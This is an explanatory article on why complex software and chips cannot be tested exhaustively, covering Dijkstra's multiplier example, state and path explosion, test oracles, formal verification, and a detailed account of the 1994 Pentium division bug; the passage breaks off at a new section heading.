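# Why complex software and digital chips cannot be tested exhaustively, and what that means for assuring learned systems

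## What exhaustive testing means and how fast the number of tests grows

Exhaustive testing means running a system on every input, or every sequence of inputs, that it could receive, and checking each result. If the checking is sound, this establishes whether the system is correct for all those inputs. Engineers can rarely do it, because the number of possible cases multiplies whenever a designer adds an input, a stored bit, a branch or a setting. Computer scientists call this combinatorial explosion, and it rules out complete testing even for some small circuits.

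People who build chips and programs therefore have to trust them on other grounds, such as mathematical proof, carefully chosen tests or statistics from use. These methods were developed for systems designed piece by piece. Engineers now want similar assurance for learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Many of these systems also work in an open environment, where nobody can list all the possible situations in advance. Which of the older methods still work there depends on why complete testing fails. A circuit that multiplies two numbers is a good example of that failure.

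### Dijkstra's multiplier

Around 1970 a favourite example of the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra was a circuit in a computer at his university. According to the documentation, the circuit multiplied two whole numbers of 27 bits each (a bit is a single 0 or 1). The number of possible multiplications is finite, so the naive way to check the circuit is to try them all. A 27-bit number can take 2^27 values, about 134 million, so there are 2^27 × 2^27 = 2^54 multiplications to try, or about 1.8 × 10^16.

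In the lecture *On the reliability of programs*, Dijkstra assumed that the machine performs 2^14 (roughly 16,000) multiplications a second. At that speed, the full test takes 2^40 seconds, which he rounded to 30,000 years. In the essay *Notes on Structured Programming*, he assumed some tens of microseconds per multiplication and arrived at more than 10,000 years. The estimates differ because the assumed speeds differ, but the argument holds with either.

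The machine would perform a negligible fraction of those multiplications in its whole working life, yet its users want all of them to be right. Dijkstra explained that nobody knows in advance which few products a program will compute, and that programmers do not want to know. A programmer writes "the product of a and b" and reasons about it without considering what a and b are, which is safe only if the multiplier is right for all values.

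He concluded first that sampling cannot give users the assurance they want, because it can leave whole classes of critical cases untried. Faults in a circuit tend to affect groups of related inputs, such as all the pairs that force a carry through every column, and a sample can miss such a group entirely. The faulty divider in Intel's Pentium processor was an expensive example in 1994. He also concluded that engineers must use the mechanism's internal structure, because if they treat it as a black box, judging it only by its inputs and outputs, they can only test it. *The Art of Software Testing* (Myers, Badgett and colleagues, 2004) shows why with a program that classifies triangles by the lengths of their sides. The program might answer correctly for every equilateral triangle except the one with sides of 3842, because a stray line singles out that case. Testing from outside would reveal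 the error only if someone tried that exact input, whereas a person reading the code would see the line.

*Exhaustive and Pseudo-Exhaustive Testing* (McCluskey, 1987) includes a small circuit that shows how knowing a circuit's structure can reduce the number of tests. The circuit has two switches, each of which passes one of its own four data lines to its output, and the same two control lines set both switches. The circuit has ten inputs, so an exhaustive test needs 2^10 = 1,024 patterns. But each output depends on only six inputs, the two control lines and its own four data lines. An engineer who knows this can test both outputs completely by running all 2^6 = 64 patterns through both switches at once. The test is complete only if each output depends on no other inputs. If a stray connection let data leak from one switch into the other, and the tester always fed both the same data, the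 64 patterns would not reveal the leak.

For software, Dijkstra wanted to go further and write programs whose structure keeps such reasoning short. He saw no reason why the number of necessary tests should not eventually fall to zero. He thought the size of programs made this urgent, because if a program has N parts and each is right with probability p, the whole program is right with a probability of about p^N. If each of a thousand parts is 99.9% likely to be right, the program has only about a 37% chance of being right.

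### The same calculation on today's machines

Dijkstra's example, the standard illustration of an impossible test, now requires only modest computing resources. One core of a modern processor can do about a billion multiplications a second, so it would finish all 2^54 in 1.8 × 10^7 seconds, or about seven months. Two hundred cores would finish in about a day.

| What the tester must cover | Number of cases | Time at a billion a second |
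| --- | --- | --- |
| One 32-bit number | 2^32, about 4.3 × 10^9 | 4 seconds |
| Two 27-bit numbers | 2^54, about 1.8 × 10^16 | 7 months |
| One 64-bit number, or two 32-bit numbers | 2^64, about 1.8 × 10^19 | 585 years |
| Two 64-bit numbers | 2^128, about 3.4 × 10^38 | 10^22 years |

Ordinary processors now multiply 64-bit numbers, and faster hardware does not make it practical to test every pair of inputs. At 10^18 multiplications a second, about the pace of the largest supercomputers, testing all 2^128 pairs would take about 10^13 years, several hundred times the age of the universe. Each extra bit of input doubles the number of cases, so a machine must be twice as fast to test them all in the same time. It took half a century to go from Dijkstra's 2^14 multiplications a second to about 2^30 on one core, an increase that allows only sixteen more bits of input to be tested in the same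 time.

Complete testing has become routine when the input is small, though. According to *Verifying Bit-Manipulations of Floating-Point* (Lee, Sharma and Aiken, 2016), running a 32-bit sine function on every possible input takes about 30 seconds on one core, while the 64-bit version would take more than 4,000 years. Such tests can find errors. *RLIBM-32* (2021) reports that several functions in glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, did not return the correctly rounded result on several million 32-bit inputs, while its own ten functions were right on all of them.

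Gladman, Innocente and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single, Double, Double Extended, and Quadruple Precision*, ran the same kind of test on thirteen mathematical libraries. They tested functions of one 32-bit number on every possible input, so the largest error they found is the largest there is. Functions of two 32-bit numbers, or of one 64-bit number, have too many inputs to test them all, so they searched for large errors instead. Their program repeatedly halves the range of inputs, tries about a million random values in each half, and continues with the halves that have the biggest errors. The largest error it finds is only a lower bound on the true maximum.

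### When testing can show the absence of bugs

If a function has few enough inputs to test them all, and there is a correct answer to compare with each output, a full run with no errors shows that the function is correct on every input. Such a run takes half a minute for a 32-bit sine routine. Dijkstra's best-known sentence, that program testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence", is therefore false if taken literally. He ruled out the complete test of the multiplier because, by his own arithmetic, it would take too long.

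The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* adds two more exceptions. Tests show whether a function is correct for the inputs they cover, and sometimes those are the only inputs anyone cares about, such as every date within 10,000 years of today. Tests can also complete a proof. A programmer divides the inputs into classes, proves that if the function is correct for one member of a class it is correct for all of them, and then tests one member of each class.

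That last recipe requires a proof, but testers often rely on a guess instead. In *The Hoffman Heuristic*, Kelly (2006) describes being asked to test a form with two drop-down lists of 48 times each. He sorted the times into morning and afternoon, added some special values such as noon and midnight, and after half an hour said he was fairly confident. The colleague who had set the exercise then took about ten minutes to write and run a short script that tried every value. It found a fault at a time Kelly had never picked because he had assumed it would behave like the others in its group. Kelly named the lesson after Doug Hoffman, a tester who needed four billion computations on a massively parallel computer to expose two errors. If two inputs out of 2^32 are bad, a random sample of a million has about one chance in 2,000 of including either.

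Mathematics can also make larger exhaustive searches possible. Lefèvre, Ly and Zimmermann, in *Computing hard-to-round cases of sin, cos, tan in double precision*, searched the whole range of 64-bit inputs for those whose sine, cosine or tangent is hardest to round correctly. Checking one input against a high-precision reference can take around 10,000 processor cycles, which is far too slow for 2^64 inputs. They instead grouped the inputs into sequences in which each input differs from the next by very nearly a whole number of turns of the circle. The sine barely changes along such a sequence, so the program can get from one value to the next with three additions and a comparison. The search is still brute force, visiting the inputs one by one, but it is feasible because it uses the kind of structural knowledge that Dijkstra had asked for.

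### Stored state, program paths and timing

So far the result has depended only on the current input. Most chips and programs also have a state, which is all the information they currently store, and what they do next depends on both state and input. Take a chip with 25 input pins and 50 one-bit memory cells. Without the cells, a complete test needs 2^25 patterns, which takes a thirtieth of a second at a billion patterns per second. With them, the tester must try every input in every state, which is 2^25 × 2^50 = 2^75 combinations, or about 3.8 × 10^22. That takes 1.2 million years at the same rate. It also assumes that the tester can put the chip directly into any state, but reaching a particular state through the pins alone may take a long sequence of inputs. Software has the same problem on a larger scale. Myers and colleagues point out that the way an airline reservation system handles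 a booking depends on earlier bookings, so a complete test would have to cover all possible sequences of transactions.

Kaner (1997), in *The Impossibility of Complete Testing*, describes a bug of this kind that he had helped write. An office telephone kept a list of the calls on hold. Users could hold up to ten calls, but the programmers gave the list room for twenty to be safe. They also had the phone clear the list whenever it went idle. They forgot about callers who hang up while on hold. Each of these calls stayed on the list invisibly and took up a spare place. The phone failed only if eleven callers hung up while on hold, without the phone going idle in between, and the user then put ten more calls on hold. The tenth call needed a twenty-first place, and the phone went out of service. Its calls passed to up to two backup phones, which could fill up and crash in turn.

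The obvious laboratory test for the forgotten case is to put a call on hold, let the caller hang up, and check the phone. The phone passes because it goes idle a few instructions after the caller hangs up, which erases the evidence of the bug. Stockbrokers trying out the system found the bug when their phones crashed at the busiest times. Engineers call a fault that passes all checks and reaches users an escaped defect.

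Another way to count the possibilities is by the paths that execution can take through the code. Myers's example is a program of 10 to 20 statements with a single loop. The loop body has five paths through it and runs between one and twenty times. One round gives 5 paths, two rounds give 5 × 5 = 25, and the total is 5 + 5^2 + ... + 5^20, or about 10^14. If each test took five minutes to write, run and check, testing every path would take about a billion years. An automatic tester running a million tests a second would need just under four years. Kaner remarks that even a first-term student would probably write a more complex program than this one. Gay (2016), in *Path Coverage*, gives 3,656,158,440,062,976 as the number of tests for another short loop of at most twenty rounds. That is exactly 6^20, the number of paths through twenty rounds of a loop body with six paths, and about thirty times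 Myers's total.

Timing multiplies the number of cases again, because a program can execute its steps in many different orders on the same input. Many programs run several threads, which are sequences of steps that proceed side by side and share memory. The processor may switch between threads after any step. If two threads have 20 steps each, the order of execution depends on which 20 of the 40 places go to the first thread, so a single input can lead to 40!/(20! × 20!) orders, or about 1.4 × 10^11. A third thread of the same length raises the number to about 6 × 10^26.

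The order can change the result. Suppose each of two threads adds 1 to a shared counter in three steps: read the counter, add 1, and write the result back. The six steps can run in 20 possible orders. Only the two orders in which one thread finishes before the other starts give the right total. In the other 18, both threads read the same old value, and one of the additions is lost. A tester may run such a program thousands of times without seeing an error, because the three steps take almost no time and the processor seldom switches threads partway through them. Repeating a test does not control which order occurs.

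### Knowing whether an answer is right

These calculations give the number of runs, but a run is of little use unless somebody can judge its result. A specification is a precise statement of what the system should do for every input. A test oracle is whatever is used to judge whether a test's output is right. For the multiplier, the specification is ordinary arithmetic, and the oracle has to be a different way of multiplying, since checking the circuit against itself would prove nothing. Gladman and colleagues used a separate, higher-precision program library. Often there is no such reference, and the oracle is a person looking at a screen. Myers and colleagues insist that testers write down the expected output before they run a test, because people who have not done so tend to accept a plausible wrong answer.

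Most software has no complete specification. Without one, even an exhaustive test would show only what the program does, not what it should do. McCluskey makes the same point about circuits. To guarantee a design, an engineer would have to simulate every possible input and know the desired output for each, which designers usually consider infeasible.

Since testers cannot try everything, they measure how much they have tried. Coverage is the share of some list that a set of tests has exercised, such as the lines of the program, its branches (the points where it chooses between two paths) or the individual conditions that decide those choices. A low figure is useful because a line that no test has run could contain any error, but it is easy to read too much into a high one. Kaner complains of vendors who told customers that full line and branch coverage amounted to complete testing. Such coverage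 can miss bugs like the one in his telephone example, which depended on how often something had happened before.

Testing every path through a program can still miss a simple mistake. Myers and colleagues give the example of a program that should report whether two numbers a and b differ by less than c. The programmer writes the condition as a − b < c, forgetting to take the absolute value. With c = 2, the program correctly reports that 5 and 4 are close and that 9 and 1 are not. These two tests cover both paths but miss the mistake. For 1 and 9, the difference is −8, which is less than 2, so the program wrongly reports that they are close. Path testing also cannot reveal a path that the programmer forgot to write, such as the one for callers who hang up while on hold.

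### Design faults and manufacturing faults

Testing a chip can mean looking for design faults or for manufacturing faults. A design fault is an error in the plan, so every copy of the chip has it. A manufacturing fault is damage to one copy, such as a broken wire or two wires that touch. Designers look for design faults before production, mostly by simulation. Manufacturers check every chip they make for damage, and have to do it quickly. Almost all software faults are design faults, because copying a program hardly ever changes it.

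Tests that work well for checking a chip's design can be poor at detecting defective copies of the chip. McCluskey examined eight input patterns that an engineer had chosen to check the design of his ten-input circuit. They caught 68% of the faults in which a single point in the circuit is stuck at 0 or 1. If 90% of manufactured chips have no defects, about 33,000 of every million chips that pass this test would be defective, at a time when the industry was aiming for fewer than 100. Adding four patterns raised the detection rate to 100%.

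Damage can also defeat a test that looks exhaustive. McCluskey gives the example of a circuit with three inputs and no memory, for which eight patterns should be a complete test. If a short circuit feeds the output back to one of the inputs, the damaged copy gains a memory that the design lacks. Its output for some patterns then depends on its previous output, and such a pattern doesn't reveal the fault if the previous output is also the right answer for it. All eight patterns can pass if they are applied in an unlucky order. If a fault can add any number of extra states, no complete test exists. Manufacturers therefore decide beforehand which kinds of damage to look for, and add circuitry, known as scan chains, that lets them set and read the memory cells directly.

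### Grounds for trust other than complete testing

For design faults, the most direct substitute for exhaustive testing is formal verification, a mathematical proof, usually by machine, that a design meets its specification for all inputs. A proof does not have to check inputs one at a time, so it can be feasible even when there are 2^128 of them. But it shows only that the design agrees with its specification. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* stresses that this is narrower than correctness, because the specification may be wrong or may rest on an assumption that fails in practice, such as that no other program is writing to the same file. A program proven to sort names in descending order is still wrong for a customer who wanted them in ascending order.

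Statistical testing offers weaker assurance, but it requires only an oracle for the cases tried, not a specification of the whole system. If testers draw cases at random according to the operational profile, which is how often each kind of input occurs in real use, the failure rate they see estimates the rate users will see. Testers who are hunting for bugs pick strange inputs instead, because those are more likely to cause failures, so their results are a poor measure of daily reliability. A long run of ordinary use, in turn, gives little evidence of how the system handles strange inputs. The stockbrokers' phones are an example of testing with the wrong profile, since the same phone might have run for years on a quiet desk.

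Where a failure could hurt people, developers in several industries must also explain why their evidence is enough. They do this with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a machine that relied on Dijkstra's multiplier, they might cite a proof that the circuit's design is correct, factory tests on the particular chip, and records of how similar machines had performed. They would also have to state what the machine was for, since a multiplier that is good enough for payroll may not be good enough for an aircraft.

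## The Pentium division bug of 1994

In the autumn of 1994, users learned that the Pentium, Intel's newest processor for personal computers, got some divisions wrong. The errors were rare and mostly tiny, but the fault lay in the design, so every Pentium made the same errors on the same numbers. The fault, known as the FDIV bug after the chip's instruction for dividing floating-point numbers, cost Intel $475 million.

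The fault was in a table of 2,048 small numbers that the chip used to find each digit of a quotient. Nobody could have tested every pair of numbers a Pentium can divide, but checking every cell of the table would have been easy and would have exposed the bug.

### How the Pentium divides

Computers store a floating-point number as a significand and a power of two, much as scientists write 6.02 × 10^23. To divide two such numbers, the chip subtracts the exponents and divides the significands. Only the second step is hard. The significands, here called p and d, are both at least 1 and less than 2.

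Intel's earlier 486 processor used binary long division, which gives one bit of the quotient per step. The Pentium used SRT division, named after its inventors Sweeney, Robertson and Tocher, in a base-4 version that gives two bits per step. Each quotient digit is −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 instead of the usual 0, 1, 2 or 3. A circuit can double a binary number by shifting it one place and negate it by little more than flipping its bits, so it can easily compute all five multiples of the divisor d. Computing 3d would need an extra addition.

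Edelman (1997), in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*, sets out the procedure. It starts with p(0) = p. At each step the chip picks a digit q(k), subtracts that many divisors from the remainder, and multiplies what is left by 4:

p(k+1) = 4(p(k) − q(k)d)

The quotient is q(0) + q(1)/4 + q(2)/16 and so on. School long division follows the same rule with 10 in place of 4 and the digits 0 to 9.

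The divider must choose digits that keep the remainder within the limit |p(k)| ≤ 8d/3, because the remaining digits can add up to at most 2 + 2/4 + 2/16 + ... = 8/3, which happens when they are all 2. Each digit must therefore be within 2/3 of p(k)/d to keep the next remainder within the limit. So 2 is valid when p(k)/d is between 4/3 and 8/3, 1 is valid between 1/3 and 5/3, and 0 is valid between −2/3 and 2/3. The ranges for the negative digits mirror those for the positive ones.

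These ranges overlap, so sometimes two digits are valid. To divide 1.875 by 1, the chip can start with 2, which leaves 4 × (1.875 − 2) = −0.5. The next digit can then be −1 or 0. Choosing −1 leads to the digits 2, −1, 2, and choosing 0 leads to 2, 0, −2. Both sequences give the correct quotient, since 2 − 1/4 + 2/16 and 2 − 2/16 both equal 1.875.

Because of the overlaps, the chip can choose a digit using an approximate remainder. It uses the seven leading bits of the remainder, which give its value to within 1/8, and the four bits of the divisor after the leading 1, which give its value to within 1/16. Those eleven bits select one of 2^11 = 2,048 cells in a table, and the cell holds the digit.

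The overlaps allow a choice between two valid digits, but the method never recovers from an invalid one. Some contemporary accounts described it as partly self-correcting, which Edelman calls a popular misconception. In the faulty Pentium, five cells near the top of the table hold 0 where they should hold 2. A remainder that lands in one of these cells is just below the limit of 8d/3. Subtracting 2d and multiplying by 4 would keep it below that limit. Subtracting nothing and multiplying by 4 makes it almost 32d/3, about four times the limit, and no later digits can make up the difference.

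### A division that fails

The best-known division that triggers the bug is 4195835/3145727. Coe (1994), in *details of FDIV bug in Pentium*, reported typing (4195835 / 3145727) × 3145727 into the Windows calculator on a Pentium and getting 4195579, which is 256 too low. The correct quotient is 1.33382045 to eight decimal places, and the Pentium's was 1.33373907.

Scaled to significands, the dividend is about 1.000365 and the divisor about 1.4999995. Applying the rule gives these steps:

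| Step | Remainder divided by divisor | Valid digits | Digit used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.66691 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1.33236 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | −1.32944 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | −1.31775 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | −1.27098 | −1 | −1 |
| 6 | −1.08393 | −1 | −1 |
| 7 | −0.33572 | −1 or 0 | −1 |
| 8 | 2.65712 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.62848 | 2 | 0 |

At step 9 the remainder itself is about 3.943. With the right digit, the next remainder would be 4 × (3.943 − 3) = 3.77. The chip uses 0 instead, which gives 4 × 3.943 = 15.77. Its circuit can only represent remainders from −8 to just under 8, so 15.77 wraps around to 15.77 − 16 = −0.23. The chip divides correctly from there, but it starts from a remainder that is 16 too small.

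This also explains the 256. By that point the chip has multiplied the remainder by 4 nine times, so the missing 16 corresponds to 16/4^9 = 2^−14 in the scaled dividend. Scaling had divided 4195835 by 2^22, and 2^22 × 2^−14 is 2^8, or 256. *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* (Pratt, 1995) shows that the loss is always a power of two, or three times a power of two, for divisors near the edge of the faulty cells. *The Pentium division Flaw* (Deley) traces another failing division, 5506153/294911, bit by bit, and finds that it also reaches a faulty cell at the ninth step.

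### Why the bad cells are so hard to reach

The Pentium fails on only about one random division in 9 billion, even though five of the 2,048 cells in its lookup table are bad and every division makes a dozen or more lookups. Failures are this rare because of a shortcut in the way the chip adds.

Adding two long binary numbers is slow because a carry may have to travel through every place. The Pentium's divider postpones the carries by using carry-save addition, which stores the remainder as two numbers that add up to it, one for the sums and one for the carries. In decimal, 499 + 222 would be stored as 611 for the sums and 110 for the carries. For the table lookup, the chip adds only the leading bits of the two numbers. Dropping the rest can make the total too low by up to 1/4, so the chip reads either the correct row of the table or the row below it.

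Edelman proves that a division can reach a bad cell only from the cell directly beneath it, which he calls the foothold. It can move from the foothold to the bad cell only if it entered the foothold from the topmost cell for −1 or −2, with the discarded bits as large as possible. The example above took this route. At step 7 the lookup landed one row low and gave −1 instead of 0, which was still a valid digit but raised the remainder close to the limit. At step 8 it again landed one row low, on the foothold. At step 9 it landed on the correct row, but that cell held the wrong digit.

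Such coincidences require long runs of ones in both stored numbers, which must come from the divisor. Coe and his co-author Tang proved that a division can fail only if bits 5 to 10 of the divisor after the binary point are all ones, and Edelman gives a new proof. The first four bits must also select one of the five faulty columns: 0001, 0100, 0111, 1010 or 1101. Together these conditions leave 5 divisors in 1,024 at risk. For those divisors, about one dividend in 43 million fails on average.

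Edelman also shows that the error cannot occur before the ninth step. The first eight digits are therefore always right, and the error in dividing two significands never exceeds about 0.00005.

The at-risk divisors lie just below 3, 9, 15, 21 and 27, or just below those numbers multiplied by a power of two. The divisor in Coe's example is 3 × 2^20 − 1. Programmers could avoid the bug by having their software check the divisor for the six ones and, if they were present, multiply the dividend and divisor by 15/16 before dividing. This leaves the quotient unchanged but moves the divisor out of the at-risk ranges.

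### Discovery and recall

Intel found the bug first. Accounts differ on who noticed it and when, but most date the discovery to May or June 1994, about a year after the Pentium went on sale. The company prepared a corrected chip but did not tell its customers about the bug.

Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, found the bug independently. According to his *Pentium FDIV flaw* (2011), he was counting prime numbers and summing the reciprocals of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two. He had spread the work over several computers and added a Pentium in March 1994. In June his count of primes disagreed with a published value. He spent the summer searching some 3,000 lines of his own code and found a compiler bug, which he thought was the cause. On 4 October he noticed a new discrepancy between the Pentium's sums of reciprocals and those from a 486.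 He traced it to 1/824633702441, whose divisor is just below 3 × 2^38.

Nicely then ruled out other causes. He reproduced the error in a different programming language, in a spreadsheet, and on a second Pentium with a different motherboard. A 486 with the same type of internal connections as his Pentium gave the right answer. On 22 October he tried a third Pentium, on display in an office supply shop, and it failed too. He could detect the error only because he had a test oracle, which is a way to tell whether a result is correct. He calculated each reciprocal twice, once with the chip's own division and once with high-precision integer software, and he compared results from different processors.

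Intel's technical support had no explanation for him, so on 30 October he e-mailed about a dozen journalists and programmers. The trade press reported the bug on 7 November, and CNN covered it two weeks later.

At first Intel offered replacements only to customers who needed them. According to Gwennap's *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*, in the newsletter *Microprocessor Report*, Intel's telephone staff sent new chips to callers who did heavy numerical work, against a $400 deposit, and tried to talk other callers out of a replacement. Gwennap expected this programme to cost less than $10 million. He estimated that Intel had shipped four to five million faulty chips and that replacing them all would cost over $1 billion.

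On 12 December IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers. Eight days later Intel (1994) offered to replace the chip for any owner who asked, and apologised for a policy that had seemed "arrogant and uncaring" to some people. It still called the flaw an extremely minor technical problem. Intel's *1994* annual report records a pretax charge of $475 million for replacing and writing off processors. The Moscow Times' *'Minor' Chip Flaw* reported that Intel's profit for the quarter fell to $372 million, from $594 million a year earlier.

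### What was wrong with the table

In an explanation published in November 1994, Intel stated that its engineers had calculated the table correctly, but that a script had left out a few entries when copying them into the chip's circuitry. Other accounts at the time gave the number of missing entries as five.

Thirty years later, Shirriff (2024) checked this against the chip itself in *Intel's $475 million error*. He removed the metal layers from a faulty Pentium, used a microscope to record where the table's circuit had transistors, and worked out the table's contents from the pattern. He found 16 missing entries, one in each column of the table.

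This pattern is consistent with a mathematical mistake in placing the table's top boundary. The line 8d/3 marks the top of the region where the table must hold 2. Since a lookup may land one row too low, the designers had to lower some of the table's other boundary lines by 1/8. They should have left the top line where it was, because a remainder just below it can still land on the correct row. The Pentium's table follows a top line lowered by 1/8, which cuts off the top cell in every column.

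Pratt had suspected the same mistake in 1995 from the chip's wrong answers alone. Shirriff's reading of the chip shows what it contains, but the cause is still an inference. The inference is strong because a copying error would be unlikely to remove exactly the top cell of each column. Shirriff suspects that Intel's statement was technically true but misleading, and that the "script" was the program that calculated the table.

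Eleven of the 16 missing entries do no harm because no division can reach them. Shirriff's simulations indicate that this was luck. Where two digits are valid, the Pentium's table tends to hold the higher one, which subtracts more and keeps the remainder away from the top of the table. He estimates that if the choice between valid digits had been arbitrary, perhaps one division in 1,000 would have gone wrong, and Intel's testers would almost certainly have noticed.

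Robert Colwell, who designed a later Intel processor, gave a third explanation in a book. He wrote that managers pressed the engineers to shrink the table shortly before release, and that the engineers relied on a faulty proof that this was safe. Shirriff doubts this account because it says the Pentium inherited its table from the 486, which had no such table, and because the Pentium's circuit still had eight unused rows that anyone trying to save space could have removed.

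Intel's designers corrected the table by filling every unused cell at its top and bottom with 2, which was simpler than adding the missing entries. The change removed the jagged edge where the mistake had been and reduced the circuit from 112 rows to 74.

The distinction between a copying error and a wrong formula matters for testing. The Pentium had a built-in circuit that ran through the table's addresses and condensed the digits into a 13-bit checksum. A damaged table had only about one chance in 8,000 of giving the right checksum, so the test was nearly exhaustive. But the circuit checked for manufacturing faults by comparing each chip's table with the intended one, so it could not detect that the intended table was wrong.

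### Why testing missed it

At a failure rate of one in 9 billion, testers who divide random numbers need about 9 billion divisions, on average, to find one failure. Gwennap gives the peak rate of a 100 MHz Pentium as 220 billion divisions a day, or about 39 clock cycles per division, so 9 billion divisions take about 3.5 × 10^11 cycles.

The time this takes depends on what runs the test. Before a chip exists, engineers can run its design in a software simulator or on an emulator, reprogrammable hardware set up to behave like the chip. Intel's *Pre-Silicon Validation of Pentium* reports that software simulation runs at tens of cycles a second and that the Pentium emulator reached 300,000.

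| What runs the divisions | Cycles per second | Time for one expected failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A 66 MHz Pentium | 66 million | 1.5 hours |
| The emulator at its reported speed | 300,000 | 2 weeks |
| A slower emulator | 100,000 | 6 weeks |
| Software simulation | 30 | 370 years |

In 9 billion divisions, the expected number of failures is one, but the chance of at least one is 63%. Raising that chance to 95% takes about three times as many divisions. The testers would also have to check each quotient, for instance against the result from a 486, which adds to the time.

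Software simulation therefore had no realistic chance of finding the bug with random numbers. The emulator could have found it by doing nothing but division for weeks, but Intel also needed it to run operating systems and applications. On the first chips, the same test would have taken an afternoon or a night. Gwennap reports that by December 1994 Intel had run more than a trillion test cases. A single 66 MHz chip could do a trillion divisions in a week, and about 110 of them would be wrong. Shirriff describes the errors as too rare for Intel to spot but frequent enough for one user to find. Intel's tests before the release did miss them, but it could have run enough divisions in that time to find them.

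Signs and exponents do not affect the bug, so an exhaustive test needs to cover only every pair of significands. For 32-bit numbers there are 2^46 pairs, which one 66 MHz Pentium would take about 16 months to test. Pratt listed 9,915 failing pairs of this size and estimated that he had missed about 600 more whose errors were too small to distinguish from ordinary rounding. For 1,738 pairs, the quotient is wrong even at 32-bit precision. For 64-bit numbers there are 2^104 pairs, and the same chip would need about 4 × 10^17 years.

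Checking the table is a much smaller task. Each cell covers a narrow range of divisors d and remainders p. A program can check all 2,048 cells with one short calculation each, discarding any remainders beyond 8d/3 and confirming that the stored digit is within 2/3 of p/d for the rest. The program must not reuse the formula that produced the table, because a check with the same wrongly lowered line would have approved the faulty table.

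Pratt thinks testers may have overlooked the cells for another reason. Testers often try to cover every part of a design, but they don't try to test cells they believe are unreachable. Hand-picked tests would then not find the missing entries, and random tests would have a better chance. It is unknown whether Intel's engineers believed the cells were unreachable, but the mistake would have been easy to make, since 11 of the 16 were. Pratt also warns against proofs checked by hand, because they can make people so confident that they see little need for a machine-checked one.

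After the bug became public, two researchers devised ways to catch such errors. One of them, the numerical analyst William Kahan, wrote a test program that runs on the finished chip. According to Edelman, the program concentrates on numbers at and near the boundaries between regions of the table, where mistakes are most likely, so it has a better chance of finding a fault than a test using random numbers.

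Bryant (1996), in *Bit-Level Analysis of an SRT Divider Circuit*, used formal verification instead. His method could not verify the whole divider at once, so he verified a single step. His specification, which did not mention the table's boundary lines, required only that whenever the remainder entering a step is within the limit, the remainder leaving it is also within the limit and equals 4(p − qd). Since every step uses the same circuit, a proof for one step covers them all. He converted the circuit and the specification into binary decision diagrams, which store logical functions compactly and let a computer compare them for all inputs together. The check took about ten minutes on a workstation. It succeeded with a correct table and failed when he changed the five entries from 2 to 0.

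Bryant's check covers every remainder within the limit, whether or not a real division could produce it, so nobody has to decide which cells are reachable. Edelman points out that such a checker may therefore reject a sound table because of cells that no division ever uses. Bryant knew which part of the chip to examine because the bug had already been found. He also worked from Coe's reconstruction of that part rather than Intel's own design, and left out rounding and exponents. But the software he needed had existed in universities for over five years, and Intel later used proof extensively on its arithmetic circuits.

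### One error in 27,000 years or one in 24 days

Intel and IBM publicly disagreed about the size of the risk while Intel was still refusing to replace every chip. Intel estimated that a typical spreadsheet user would encounter the bug once in 27,000 years, while IBM Research (1994) concluded that it could happen every 24 days.

Intel assumed that all bit patterns are equally likely, which gives one failure in 9 billion divisions, and that a spreadsheet user performs 1,000 divisions a day. On those assumptions an error occurs once in 9 million days. (That is closer to 25,000 years than 27,000, but the difference hardly matters here.)

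IBM changed both assumptions. Its researchers pointed out that people mostly calculate with simple decimal numbers, and that these often produce at-risk divisors. Computers cannot store 4.1 or 1.1 exactly in binary, so 4.1 − 1.1 comes out very slightly below 3, with a long run of ones in its binary digits. When the researchers added and subtracted ten random amounts such as $4.57, about one result in 300 was at risk. They assumed that typically one divisor in 1,000 is at risk and that one dividend in 100,000 fails with such a divisor, which gives one failure in 100 million divisions. They also assumed that a user's spreadsheet spends 15 minutes a day recalculating, at about 5,000 divisions a second, or 4.2 million a day.

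The two estimates differ by a factor of about 375,000. Different assumptions about which numbers users divide account for a factor of 90, and different assumptions about how many divisions they run per day account for the remaining factor of 4,200. Both are parts of the operational profile, which neither company had measured from real users.

Gwennap found IBM's figure for the number of divisions absurd, because most spreadsheets recalculate in a fraction of a second and mostly repeat earlier divisions. A repeated division gives the same answer every time, so it adds no new chance of failure. He also noted that IBM sold a competing processor. Nicely thought Intel's figure was somewhat optimistic but closer to the truth. He noted that roughly a million people had used Pentiums for over a year without reporting the error. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the chip gave no sign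 that anything was wrong and over 80% of the errors lay beyond the sixth digit, but it does suggest that few of the errors did noticeable damage.

IBM's point about the numbers themselves is better supported. Pratt ran a program that began with the number 1 and repeatedly added, subtracted, multiplied and divided the results at random. The Pentium made 12 errors in 50 million divisions. He then divided pairs of what he called "bruised" integers, which were whole numbers from 1 to 100 with a millionth subtracted from each. The Pentium gave 0.333329 for 4.999999/14.999999, when the correct answer is 0.33333329.

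| Numbers the chip divides | Failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| Random bit patterns (Intel) | 1 in 9 billion |
| Simulated spreadsheet arithmetic (IBM Research) | 1 in 100 million |
| Results of random calculations starting from 1 (Pratt) | 1 in 4 million |
| Bruised integers, counting only errors above one in a million (Pratt) | 1 in 400 |

The same fault thus has failure rates that differ by a factor of more than 20 million, depending on the numbers the chip receives. Shirriff objects that anyone who divides bruised integers has already accepted inaccurate data. That is fair for a number cut off after six digits, but not for the computed result of 4.1 − 1.1, which is wrong only in about the sixteenth digit. The Pentium can turn this into an error in the fifth.

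The number of divisions varies just as widely between users. Gwennap estimated that engineering programs might perform up to 100 million a day, which at Intel's failure rate would mean an error about every three months. Under its first replacement policy, Intel tried to find customers who ran such programs by asking callers what they used their computers for. But few owners know which divisions their software performs, just as Dijkstra's programmers did not know which products their programs would compute.

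## How chip makers check designs they cannot test in full

Design errors, like the Pentium's, and damage to individual chips require different checks. Manufacturers usually have at most a few minutes to test each chip for damage, whereas designers can spend years checking a design through simulation and proof.

### One stuck wire at a time

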